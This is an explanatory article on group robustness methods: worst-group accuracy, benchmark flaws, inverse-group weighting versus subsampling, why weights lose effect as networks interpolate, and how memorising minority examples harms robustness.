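# Reweighting rare examples to break spurious correlations: group robustness methods and their use in reinforcement learning

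## Spurious correlations, groups and worst-group accuracy

Group robustness is a branch of machine learning that deals with models that are accurate on average but fail on particular kinds of input. A common cause is that a model relies on a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data only because of how people gathered them. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives the example of networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays, which relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital.

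Many group robustness methods give more weight to the rare training examples in which the spurious correlation does not hold. The founding papers, from 2018 to 2022, deal with classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. A similar problem exists in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, whenever the reward matches the outcome its designer wanted in all but a few training episodes. The classifier case is simpler, so it comes first.

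### Standard training and the Waterbirds dataset

Standard training picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training set. The technical literature calls it empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Write x_i for the i-th input, y_i for its label (the recorded correct answer), θ for the model's adjustable numbers, and ℓ for a loss function, which grows as the model's output moves away from the label. With n training examples, standard training looks for the θ that minimises

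(1/n) · Σ ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i)

Every example in this sum has the same weight, 1/n. A kind of example that makes up one percent of the data therefore gets one percent of the total weight, however important it is to the person who will use the model.

The usual example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built to illustrate spurious correlations in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to label each picture "waterbird" (seabirds and waterfowl) or "landbird" (all other birds). In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background and 5% on the other one.

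The bird is the core feature here because it determines the correct label in every picture. The background is a spurious attribute because it agrees with the label in most training pictures but does not determine it. A group consists of all examples with the same label and the same value of the spurious attribute. Two labels and two backgrounds give four groups. The two small groups, in which the background is the one usually paired with the other label, are the minority groups.

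| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Accuracy of a background-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |
| All | 4,795 | 100% | 95.0% |

Some papers assign these counts to the wrong groups. Kirichenko and colleagues and Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, both give 3,498 as the number of waterbirds on water and 56 as the number of landbirds on water. But Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, give the smallest group as 56 waterbirds on land. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a network's internal representation of an image, lists counts for all four groups that agree with Sagawa and colleagues.

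The last column of the table describes an imaginary classifier whose only input is the background. It answers "landbird" for land and "waterbird" for water. Its training accuracy is

(3,498 + 1,057) / 4,795 = 4,555 / 4,795 = 95.0%

and it gets all 240 remaining pictures wrong. No rule based on the background alone does better, because 98.4% of the pictures with a land background show landbirds and 85.2% of those with a water background show waterbirds. For comparison, a classifier that answers "landbird" every time scores 76.8%. So the background is worth about 18 percentage points to a program that has no information about the bird at all, and by the usual standard of average accuracy that program looks good.

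### Worst-group accuracy

The remedy on the measuring side is to score each group separately and report the lowest score. For a classifier f and a group g with n_g examples, let

Acc_g(f) = (number of examples in g that f labels correctly) / n_g

Worst-group accuracy is the minimum of Acc_g(f) over all groups g. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) expresses this as an error to minimize, the maximum over groups of the expected 0–1 loss (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one). The background-only classifier has a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

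Average accuracy uses the same ingredients and mixes them by group size:

average accuracy = Σ (n_g / n) · Acc_g(f)

In this sum, the coefficient of waterbirds on land is 56/4,795, or 0.012. A model could misclassify all of them and lose only 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy, which a slight improvement on landbirds in forests would more than offset.

Real networks fail less completely than the imaginary classifier, but they show the same pattern. Liu and colleagues report that a network with standard training reached 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds test images. Its accuracy was 99.3% on landbirds on land, 96.3% on waterbirds on water, 73.3% on landbirds on water and 72.6% on waterbirds on land. The network misclassified more than a quarter of the waterbirds on land, which the average accuracy barely reflects.

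Sagawa and colleagues split each bird type in the Waterbirds test set evenly between the two backgrounds, with 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each, because a test set with the training proportions would have contained too few rare cases to measure accuracy on them. A classifier that uses only the background would score 50% in a plain average over these images. But when Sagawa and colleagues report average test accuracy, they weight each group by its share of the training set. Average accuracy on Waterbirds therefore normally means accuracy on data that resemble the training data, where the shortcut works.

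Small groups can also do badly because their class is rare. Waterbirds has 3,682 landbirds and only 1,113 waterbirds, so a model trained on it will tend to predict "landbird" on any background. This is probably why waterbirds on water, a majority group with a helpful background, still scored three points below landbirds on land. *Change is Hard* (2023), a study of how training and test populations can differ, calls this problem class imbalance and treats it as separate from spurious correlation. It also separates out attribute imbalance, where one value of the attribute is rarer than another. Real datasets often combine several of these problems, as Waterbirds does. A low worst-group accuracy is therefore evidence that something is wrong for that group, but it does not by itself establish that a spurious correlation is the cause.

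### Four benchmarks and their flaws

Some labels in Waterbirds are wrong. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) found landbirds labelled as waterbirds, as well as pictures with an extra bird because the background photograph already contained one. A species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still marks three land birds, the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee, as water birds. The tern is on the 2019 list of seabirds, so these errors probably came from a text search that matched "tern" inside "Eastern" and "Western".

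With both faults corrected, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% for standard training, compared with 60% in the 2019 paper. The corrections cannot explain the whole increase, because Liu and colleagues had already reached 72.6% on the uncorrected images with different training settings.

The dataset was made for small image classifiers, but *SpurLens* (2025) used it to test multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures, without first training them on it. Every model tested was still less accurate when the background was misleading, although the dataset's pasted-together pictures may confuse such models for reasons unrelated to the background.

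Three other datasets appear alongside Waterbirds in most of the founding papers. The group counts below come from Idrissi and colleagues.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with 162,770 training images. The label is whether the person has blond hair. The spurious attribute is gender, since 24.2% of the women are blond, compared with 2.0% of the men. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 images.

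The MultiNLI training set has 206,175 pairs of sentences, each labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is the presence of a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second sentence. The crowd workers who wrote the sentences tended to use these words when asked for a contradiction. The smallest of the six groups, entailment with a negation word, has 1,521 pairs.

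CivilComments contains comments from online forums, each labeled "toxic" or "non-toxic". The spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity. In the common four-group version, the smallest group is the 12,731 toxic comments that mention no identity. *WILDS* (2020), a suite of datasets for testing models under changed conditions, has a version that tracks eight identities separately. This gives 16 groups, which overlap because a single comment can mention both women and Muslims.

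These datasets fit the definitions less neatly than Waterbirds does. In CelebA, the 71,629 women who are not blond are the largest group, though they are sometimes called a minority group, including by Liu and colleagues, because being female makes blond hair more likely. Most women in the dataset are still not blond, so a classifier that used gender alone could do no better than to answer "not blond" for everybody. Only the blond men are a minority group in the sense used for Waterbirds. The smallest group is also not always the one with the lowest accuracy. On MultiNLI, Liu and colleagues found the lowest accuracy under standard training, 67.9%, on neutral pairs with a negation word, while the smaller entailment group scored 80.4%.

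A more serious problem with MultiNLI is that negation words occur in only 14,671 of its training pairs, about 7%. The shortcut helps very little on the other 93%, so a model can hardly rely on it the way a model can rely on backgrounds in image classification.

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) trained one model in the standard way and another with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size, then compared how much probability the two gave to the correct labels in the worst test group. The logarithm of the ratio is well above zero if the spurious correlation is what makes the task hard. It was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, 1.00 for CivilComments and −0.15 for MultiNLI.

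They also checked whether each benchmark ranked methods the same way as other benchmarks of similar difficulty. Waterbirds and CelebA passed this test, but MultiNLI failed. A strong result on MultiNLI is therefore weak evidence that a method stops models from relying on shortcuts.

### Where the evidence against the shortcut lies

Suppose one classifier for Waterbirds identifies the bird and is always right, while another uses only the background. They give the same answers on all 4,555 majority images, so accuracy on those images cannot distinguish them. Collecting more majority images does not help. The two would also agree on 10,000 additional images of landbirds in forests, and adding those images would raise the background classifier's average accuracy from 95.0% to 98.4%.

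Only the other 240 images show that the label refers to the bird. They make the bird classifier's training error 5.0 percentage points lower than the background classifier's, which favours the bird classifier in standard training, but only weakly, for two reasons. First, a large network can also use the background for most images and memorise the 240 exceptions. Second, the loss functions used in practice depend on confidence as well as correctness, so the majority images still push the network towards whichever feature lets it become confident soonest. That is often the simpler feature, and Bell and colleagues cite several studies in which models relied on a spurious attribute because it was easier to learn than the intended task.

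The argument for giving rare examples more weight is that they are few and are the only ones that help show which of the two classifiers the designer intended. Reweighting can't help when there are no such examples. If every waterbird were on water and every landbird on land, both classifiers would score 100% in training, and no amount of such data would show which one was intended. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues give the example of a training set in which every cow stands on grass, so it is unclear whether the label "cow" refers to the animal or to the grass.

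Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with a version of Waterbirds that had no minority images. Standard training on it reached a worst-group accuracy of 38.4%, compared with 73.8% at the usual 95% correlation and 91.9% when they mixed the backgrounds evenly. The score probably stayed above zero because the network had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and had already learned something about how objects differ from scenery.

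In a second experiment they used networks without that head start. The images, called Dominoes, had a handwritten digit in the top half as the spurious attribute and a harder picture, such as a car or a truck, in the bottom half as the core feature. When the digit matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy fell to 0%. Upweighting cannot fix such a training set, because an empty group adds nothing to the loss at any weight. Someone first has to find or make examples in which the digit and the picture disagree.

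## Fixed weights and subsampling

If a training set has at least a few examples from every group, the simplest remedy is to give each group a fixed weight that depends on its size. This requires knowing which group each training example belongs to, but computing the weights then takes only one division per group.

### Weighting by inverse group size

Let p_g be group g's share of the training set, n_g / n. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, give the weighted objective as

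(1/n) · Σ (1/p_g) · ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i)

where g is the group of example i. Because 1/p_g = n/n_g, this is the same as taking the average loss within each group and adding up the averages. Every group then has the same total weight, whatever its size.

For Waterbirds, the weights are about 1.4 for landbirds on land, 26 for landbirds on water, 86 for waterbirds on land and 4.5 for waterbirds on water. A waterbird on land therefore counts 62 times as much as a landbird on land. The imaginary classifier that uses only the background gets two of the four groups wrong, so weighting raises its training error from 5% to 50%, which is no better than chance. A classifier that identifies the bird still has an error of zero.

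The idea comes from importance weighting, a statistical technique for learning about one population from a sample of another. *Stratified Learning* (2021) credits an influential paper that Hidetoshi Shimodaira published in 2000. Shimodaira multiplied each example's loss by w = p_test / p_train, the ratio of its frequency in the target population to its frequency in the training data. He showed that the resulting model converges to the best one for the target population as the data grow. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (2021) gives the identity behind this:

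E_test[ℓ] = E_train[w · ℓ]

On the right-hand side, each kind of input contributes p_train · (p_test / p_train) · ℓ, and the training frequency cancels. In group robustness, the target is an imaginary population in which all groups are equally common. With four groups, w = (1/4) / p_g, which differs from 1/p_g only by a constant factor, so the same θ minimises both objectives.

*Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) describes the technique as reducing bias but increasing variance. In Waterbirds, 56 images carry a quarter of the total weight, so their accidental features can have a large effect on the model. Survey statisticians measure the loss of precision with the formula (Σw)² / Σw². By that measure, the 4,795 weighted images provide about as much precision as 652 equally weighted ones.

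### Scaling the loss, sampling more often and subsampling

One way to apply the weights without discarding any data is to draw training images at random and multiply each image's loss by its weight. The other is to pick a group at random, with equal probability for each, then draw an image from that group and leave its loss unchanged. In 4,795 draws, the second method selects each waterbird on land about 21 times and never selects about 71% of the landbirds on land. Papers use "reweighting" and "upweighting" for both methods. Idrissi et al. and Sagawa et al. (2019) both used the second method.

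Averaged over many draws, weighting the examples and sampling the groups with equal probability change the model in the same way. But they differ on the small random batches that networks learn from. With weighting, a random batch of 32 Waterbirds images contains no waterbird on land 69% of the time, and any that appears has a weight of 86. With equal sampling, a batch of 32 contains eight waterbirds on land on average.

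*Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) shows how large weights can go wrong in a model with one parameter, θ. The loss has minima at θ = 1 and θ = −1. The minimum at 1 is better because it suits a group that makes up 60% of the population. That group is only 10% of the sample, so its weight is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6.

With a learning rate (step size) of 0.5, each example from this group moves θ by three times its distance from the minimum, which leaves it twice as far away on the other side. From a starting point of 1.1, θ goes to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and then −2.2, where the other group's examples move it to the worse minimum. With sampling, each such step would halve the distance. An and colleagues derive stability conditions under which scaling the loss requires a learning rate of at most 1/3 in this example, while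 sampling works with any rate up to 2.

In *Upsample or Upweight?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed the same difference in machine translation. They trained a model on 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian ones. The variance of the gradient's size between batches was 2.25 with scaled losses and 0.62 with sampling. Sampling also reduced the validation loss faster, although both methods reached the same loss with enough training.

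When Li and colleagues sampled Romanian heavily alongside French, the model began to overfit Romanian before it had finished learning French. To prevent this, they sampled the rare language heavily at first and returned to the natural proportions later.

Subsampling balances the groups by discarding data. It keeps every example in the smallest group and an equal number of random examples from each of the others. The model is then trained as usual on this subset. This leaves 224 images in Waterbirds (four groups of 56), under 5% of the data, and 5,548 images in CelebA, or 3.4%.

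Subsampling can work well even though it discards data. In Sagawa and colleagues' 2020 experiments on CelebA, a large network trained on the subsample reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%. The best result with weights on the full data was 74.4%, from a much smaller network. Average accuracy was about 89% in both cases.

### How the simple methods compare

Idrissi and colleagues tested these simple methods against more elaborate ones on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, such as learning rate and batch size, and ran each five times. They chose the combination with the best worst-group accuracy on held-out data with group labels. Their class-balanced methods balance only the classes, such as landbirds and waterbirds, so they don't need group labels during training.

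| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Class subsampling | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Class reweighting | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Group reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

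*Worst-group test accuracy in percent.*

Group reweighting improves on standard training by about five points on average, and group subsampling does just as well with a fraction of the data. One pass through the subsampled training set takes 5 minutes, compared with 33 for group reweighting and 39 for group DRO.

Group DRO, which changes the weights during training according to each group's loss, has the highest average across the four datasets, but only because of MultiNLI. On the other three, group subsampling averages 82.2%, while group reweighting and group DRO both average 81.3%. That difference is within the variation between runs.

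Class reweighting achieves about half the gain of group reweighting. Most of its gain comes from CelebA and CivilComments, where one label is much rarer than the other. On Waterbirds it adds only 0.6 points, probably because the shortcut remains. Even with balanced classes, 95% of the birds would be on the matching background.

The exception is MultiNLI, where group DRO leads by 8.4 points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too strong for a dataset with such a weak shortcut. The 7% of sentence pairs with a negation word make up three of the six groups, so balancing gives them half the total weight. Subsampling leaves only 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs. In both cases the model learns less from ordinary sentence pairs, with little benefit.

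Sagawa and colleagues found something similar in 2019. Upweighting raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA, but lowered it slightly on MultiNLI, from 66.4% to 64.8%. They thought the drop occurred because training put too much emphasis on the rare group and too little on the others. Inverse-frequency weights rest on the assumption that the smallest groups need the most help, which is not true of MultiNLI.

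### Why discarding data can help

More data normally means lower error, so it is odd that 224 images are as useful as 4,795. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation based on the tails of the data distribution, meaning its rare extreme values. The paper analyzes a linear classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. The boundary's position depends only on the points closest to it, which are the outliers of each class. A large class tends to have more extreme outliers than a small one, even if its typical members are no different.

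Suppose each example is a single number. Both classes are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the majority with mean −4 and the minority with mean +4. The boundary lies halfway between the highest majority value and the lowest minority value. With 10,000 majority examples, the highest is on average 3.85 above the majority mean, at −0.15. With 100 minority examples, the lowest is on average 2.51 below the minority mean, at 1.49.

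The boundary is therefore at about 0.67 instead of 0. New minority examples fall on the wrong side of it about 14 times as often as they would if it were at 0. Discarding 9,900 majority examples at random makes the two classes symmetrical again and brings the boundary back to about 0.

This depends on the tails of the distribution. In a uniform distribution of width 1, no value can be more than 0.5 from the centre. The most extreme of 10,000 examples is on average 0.4999 away, and the most extreme of 100 is 0.490 away, so discarding data hardly moves the boundary and has no benefit.

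When the classes are balanced but the groups are not, the boundary tilts instead of shifting. Let M be the distance of each group's centre from the origin along the core feature, and S its distance along the spurious attribute. Let X(n) be the distance from a group's centre to the most extreme of its n examples. If the classifier's direction is at an angle φ to the core feature, its margins are

majority groups: M cos φ + S sin φ − X(n_maj)

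minority groups: M cos φ − S sin φ − X(n_min)

and the classifier with the widest margin is the one that makes the smaller of these as large as possible. At φ = 0 it uses only the core feature. The majority groups then have the smaller margin, because their outliers reach further, and tilting towards the spurious attribute widens it. If the groups are the same size, the two X terms are equal and the best angle is zero. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that when X(n_maj) − X(n_min) is larger than about 2S, the classifier approaches the one it would have learned with no minority examples at all.

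Weights do not help a classifier of this kind, because weighting an example more heavily does not change where the outliers are. Subsampling removes most of the majority examples, usually including the most extreme ones.

To test the idea on real images, Chaudhuri and colleagues kept a trained network's features and fitted only its last layer to a balanced subsample. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were similar when they reduced the features to four dimensions, closer to the theory's setting. The features also had visible tails.

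This is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it, and Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude only that the effect might contribute to the success of subsampling. The theory also assumes that a linear boundary can separate the training data perfectly. For normally distributed data, this requires the classes to be further apart as the dataset grows.

### When discarding data is the wrong choice

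If the classes overlap, so that no linear boundary fits every training example, weighting can be the better method. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analysed a linear classifier with fewer features than training examples. They assumed normally distributed data and a squared loss, and put a weight on the minority class. Let δ be the number of features divided by the number of examples, and π the minority's share of the data. The weight that gives both classes the same error rate is

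(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) · δ/(2π − δ)

The first term is the usual inverse-frequency ratio, and the second is a correction that grows as data become scarce. If a fifth of the examples belong to the minority and there are five examples for every feature (π = 0.2, δ = 0.2), the usual ratio is 4 but the best weight is 7. With class centres two standard deviations from the midpoint, their formulas give an error of 5.5% with this weight and 9.1% after subsampling. Subsampling does worse because it leaves only 40% of the examples to fit the same number of features.

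The formula applies only when there are fewer features than twice the number of minority examples. With more features, no weight equalises the two error rates. In tests on photographs, Stromberg and colleagues confirmed that the best weight was larger when there were fewer examples, although the formula did not predict that weight exactly.

Equal group weights may not be the best target either. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a method that learns a separate weight for every example to improve performance on the worst group. As expected, the weights of minority groups rose and those of landbirds on land fell. But in the best models, total weight still differed between groups, and examples within the same group had quite different weights.

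Subsampling can also lower worst-group accuracy if it balances classes instead of groups. In Waterbirds, reducing the landbirds to the number of waterbirds cuts the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, identified this as the reason class subsampling lowers worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. In CelebA, the only small group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class, so class subsampling keeps all of its members and increases their share. It was the best class-balancing method LaBonte and colleagues tried on CelebA, with a worst-group accuracy of 74.1%, although Idrissi and colleagues had advised against it.

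LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on new tasks for longer than usual, with about three times the normal number of steps on CelebA. On CelebA and CivilComments, scaling the loss by class and sampling by class both helped at first, but ended up no better than training without balancing. They blame overfitting to the few minority examples in the smaller class, which have a large weight or are sampled repeatedly.

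They compromised by discarding part of the larger class and then sampling the two classes equally often. This reached 81.1% on Waterbirds and 77.6% on CivilComments, better than any of the three methods alone.

When group labels are available, the simple methods still perform well in recent work. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 training methods on clinical notes and hate speech, with the source of each text as the spurious attribute. In the training data, the positive label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and the test data had the reverse imbalance. Worst-group accuracy averaged 57% for both standard training and group DRO, 64% for sampling small groups more often and 65% for subsampling. None of the other methods exceeded 62%.

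These tests had two sources and two labels, so only four groups. Tan and colleagues warn that subsampling becomes impractical when the spurious attribute has hundreds of values, such as rare illnesses or particular medicines. The rarest value then limits how many examples of every other value can stay in the training set.

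## Why weights stop mattering when a network fits every example

Weights that have a large effect early in training can have almost none by the end. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 photographs of each. They weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other, favouring cats in some runs and dogs in others, and trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set). In the early epochs, the weights strongly affected how many test photographs a network labelled "dog". By the end, most of the weights made no visible difference.

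The 17 differently weighted models also tended to agree on individual photographs, with an average of 82% giving a test photograph the same label. Networks that differed only in their random starting values agreed 78% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because each of the 17 models was a majority vote of nine networks, which removes some of the randomness. Even so, changing the weighting from 1:256 to 256:1 seems to have affected the labels little more than changing the random seed.

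The effect of the weights faded only after the networks reached interpolation, meaning they classified every training example correctly. This can take a long time. People usually train the language model BERT on a new task for three or four epochs, but with extreme weights its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle. When Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the photographs the wrong label, the weights still had little effect, because the networks fitted the wrong labels too. Discarding examples from one class, however, had a lasting effect. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the effect of the weights faded.

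### The maximum-margin argument

The explanation starts with the loss function. Suppose there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and the sign of the model's output f(x) is its prediction. The margin of example i is m_i = y_i · f(x_i), which is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss is

ℓ(m) = ln(1 + e^(−m))

and for large margins it is almost equal to e^(−m). It gets ever closer to zero but never reaches it.

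Now take a linear model, f(x) = θ · x, that already classifies every training example correctly. Doubling θ doubles every margin and lowers every loss, without changing any prediction. No finite θ minimises the loss, so training keeps making θ longer. Let d_i be the margin divided by the length of θ, which is a fixed multiple of nothing but the example's distance from the boundary. The weighted loss is then approximately

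Σ w_i · e^(−‖θ‖ · d_i)

As ‖θ‖ grows, the examples closest to the boundary dominate this sum, whatever their weights. Suppose one example is at distance 1.0 with weight 1, and another is at distance 1.1 with weight 62. The second contributes 23 times as much loss as the first when ‖θ‖ is 10, but the first contributes 355 times as much as the second when ‖θ‖ is 100.

Training therefore ends up widening the smallest distance, and the direction of θ approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier:

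θ_MM = the θ of length 1 that maximises min_i y_i (θ · x_i)

Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved this for the unweighted logistic loss in 2018. Chaudhuri and colleagues used the same widest-margin classifier to explain why subsampling succeeds, but here ordinary training converges to it on its own.

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) gives a short argument for why weights cannot change this result. Giving an example a weight of 62 is the same as putting 62 copies of it in the training set. The copies all lie at the same point, so adding them does not change the smallest distance between the data and any given boundary. The maximum-margin classifier therefore stays the same. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proved the result for positive weights in general.

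A line of algebra gives the size of the temporary effect:

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of w has the same effect on the loss as reducing the example's margin by ln w. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land has 62 times the weight of a landbird on land, so it needs a margin about ln 62 ≈ 4.1 larger to reach the same loss. That difference is large when typical margins are 2 or 3, but very small when they are in the hundreds.

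Suppose a dataset has one majority example at −1 and one minority example at +1, and the model is f(x) = ax + b. If the minority example has weight w, the best b for a given slope a is about (ln w)/2, which puts the decision boundary at −(ln w)/(2a). With w = 62 and a slope of 5, the boundary is at −0.41, closer to the majority example. It moves to −0.10 at a slope of 20 and −0.02 at a slope of 100, almost exactly halfway between the two examples.

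But the slope grows slowly. Xu and colleagues show that the distance between the current direction and the maximum-margin direction is at most a constant divided by the logarithm of the number of training steps. Halving that bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. A weight can therefore remain useful throughout a normal training run even though it has no effect in the limit.

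The constant in the bound does depend on the weights. It is smaller when the heavily weighted examples are closest to the final boundary, so good weights can speed up training. Weights also still affect how the model fits any part of the data it cannot separate. Stromberg and colleagues could derive a best weight because the linear classifiers they analysed had few features and could not separate all the data.

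For neural networks, the theory covers only those in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Networks with the common ReLU activation qualify if they have no bias terms. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) proves a version of the theory for large networks that learn which treatment suits which patient. Positive weights leave the maximum-margin problem unchanged, but if that problem has several solutions, the weights can affect which one training reaches.

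### Weights that change during training

Some methods, such as group DRO, adjust the weights during training. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to all methods that minimise a weighted average of the examples' losses, even if the weights change at every step.

Their argument is simplest for a linear model with more parameters than training examples and a squared loss. Each training step changes θ by

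−η · Σ q_i · (θ · x_i − y_i) · x_i

where η is the learning rate and q_i is the current weight of example i. Whatever the weights are, this change is a sum of multiples of the training inputs. If there are n inputs and none of them is a combination of the others, θ can only move within an n-dimensional space. Exactly one point in that space fits all n labels. Different weights lead there by different routes, but any method that brings the training error to zero ends at that point.

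Zhai and colleagues demonstrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Standard training, fixed weights and group DRO all produced the same θ.

The theorem assumes that each example's weight converges to a positive constant, the learning rate is small and training continues indefinitely. It also assumes that the model is linear or a very wide, fully connected network, which behaves almost like a linear model because each parameter barely moves during training. For wide networks, the theorem's bound on the difference between weighted and standard training is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the width, so halving the bound takes a network 16 times as wide.

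With the logistic loss and no penalty, Zhai and colleagues could prove the result only for linear models. In a network, the parameters grow without limit, and the comparison with a linear model no longer holds. Zhai and colleagues also acknowledge the criticism that very wide networks may not represent ordinary ones. The evidence for ordinary networks is therefore mostly experimental, and Byrd and Lipton's experiments covered only fixed weights.

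Subsampling behaves differently because it breaks one of the theorem's assumptions. Discarding an example amounts to giving it a weight of zero, which the theorem excludes. The model no longer has to fit that example, so training can end at a different solution.

### Memorising the minority examples

The argument so far explains why weighted and standard training end at the same classifier, but not why that classifier does badly on minority groups. To investigate this, Sagawa and colleagues trained networks of different widths on CelebA in 2020, all with inverse-frequency weights. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of the worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. The widest networks made no training errors, but their worst-group test error was over 60%, even though their average test error was lower than the narrowest network's.

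The results on Waterbirds were similar. A small model using 90 random combinations of a pretrained network's features had a worst-group error of 26.6%. Models large enough to fit every training image had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%.

The wide CelebA networks labelled every blond man in the training set correctly but mislabelled most of those in the test set. Sagawa and colleagues describe this as memorisation, meaning that the network fits an example using details specific to it, which don't help with other examples.

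"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" suggests that a large network has two main ways to fit all the data. It can use the spurious attribute and memorise the minority examples, or use the core feature and memorise the examples in which that feature is hard to detect. Training tends towards whichever solution needs less memorisation.

Suppose the bird is too unclear to classify in 16% of the 4,795 Waterbirds images. A network that relies on the bird then has to memorise about 770 images, while one that relies on the background has to memorise only the 240 minority images. Upweighting those 240 images does not change either number.

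Subsampling leaves 224 images, half of them minority images. A network that relies on the background must then memorise 112 images, compared with about 36 if it relies on the bird. So subsampling can favour the core feature, even though it adds no information about birds.

Two properties of the data decide which solution involves less memorisation. One is the majority share, since a larger majority leaves fewer exceptions to memorise. The other is how informative the spurious feature is compared with the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues measure this by the ratio

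r = σ²_core / σ²_spurious

where the two variances describe how noisy each feature is. A high ratio means that the spurious feature is the clearer of the two.

They varied both properties in simulations with 3,000 examples. With a majority share of 90% and a ratio of 100, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. Large models did better than every small one when the groups were the same size, and they also did better when the spurious feature contained no information. Size is therefore harmful only when there is both a large majority and a clear shortcut.

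The mathematical version of the argument goes back to the maximum margin. The maximum-margin classifier points in the same direction as the shortest θ that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Memorising an example makes θ longer. For a linear model with many noise features, which it can use for memorising, Sagawa and colleagues prove that

using the spurious feature: ‖θ‖² can be as low as A + B · n_min / s²

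using the core feature: ‖θ‖² is at least C · n / s²

where n_min is the number of minority examples, n is the total number of examples, s² measures the size of the noise features, and A, B and C are constants. If the minority is small enough, the first θ is shorter. The worst-group error is then at least two thirds, whereas a model without noise features can have an error below a quarter. The proof requires fewer than one minority example in 2,000, which is far more extreme than Waterbirds, so it establishes that the effect can occur but not how large it is in practice.

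*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) isolated the role of memorisation in a similar model. The spurious attribute agreed with the label in 90% of training examples and was easier to learn than the core feature. Without noise specific to each example, the model learned the spurious attribute first, then had to switch to the core feature to fit the remaining 10%, and it classified minority test examples correctly. With such noise, it memorised the exceptions and never switched to the core feature.

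In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) also looked for memorisation inside a network trained on CelebA. For individual examples, they removed internal units until the prediction changed. Predictions for minority examples changed after fewer removals than those for other examples. Removing the units tied to a minority example improved worst-group test accuracy about 75% of the time.

They then designed a training method that reserves some units for memorisation. Each training example can use a few of these units, and the method switches all of them off for testing. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was about 80% with the reserved units off and about 45% with them on. This is good evidence that memorisation causes some of the harm, because the two figures come from the same trained network.

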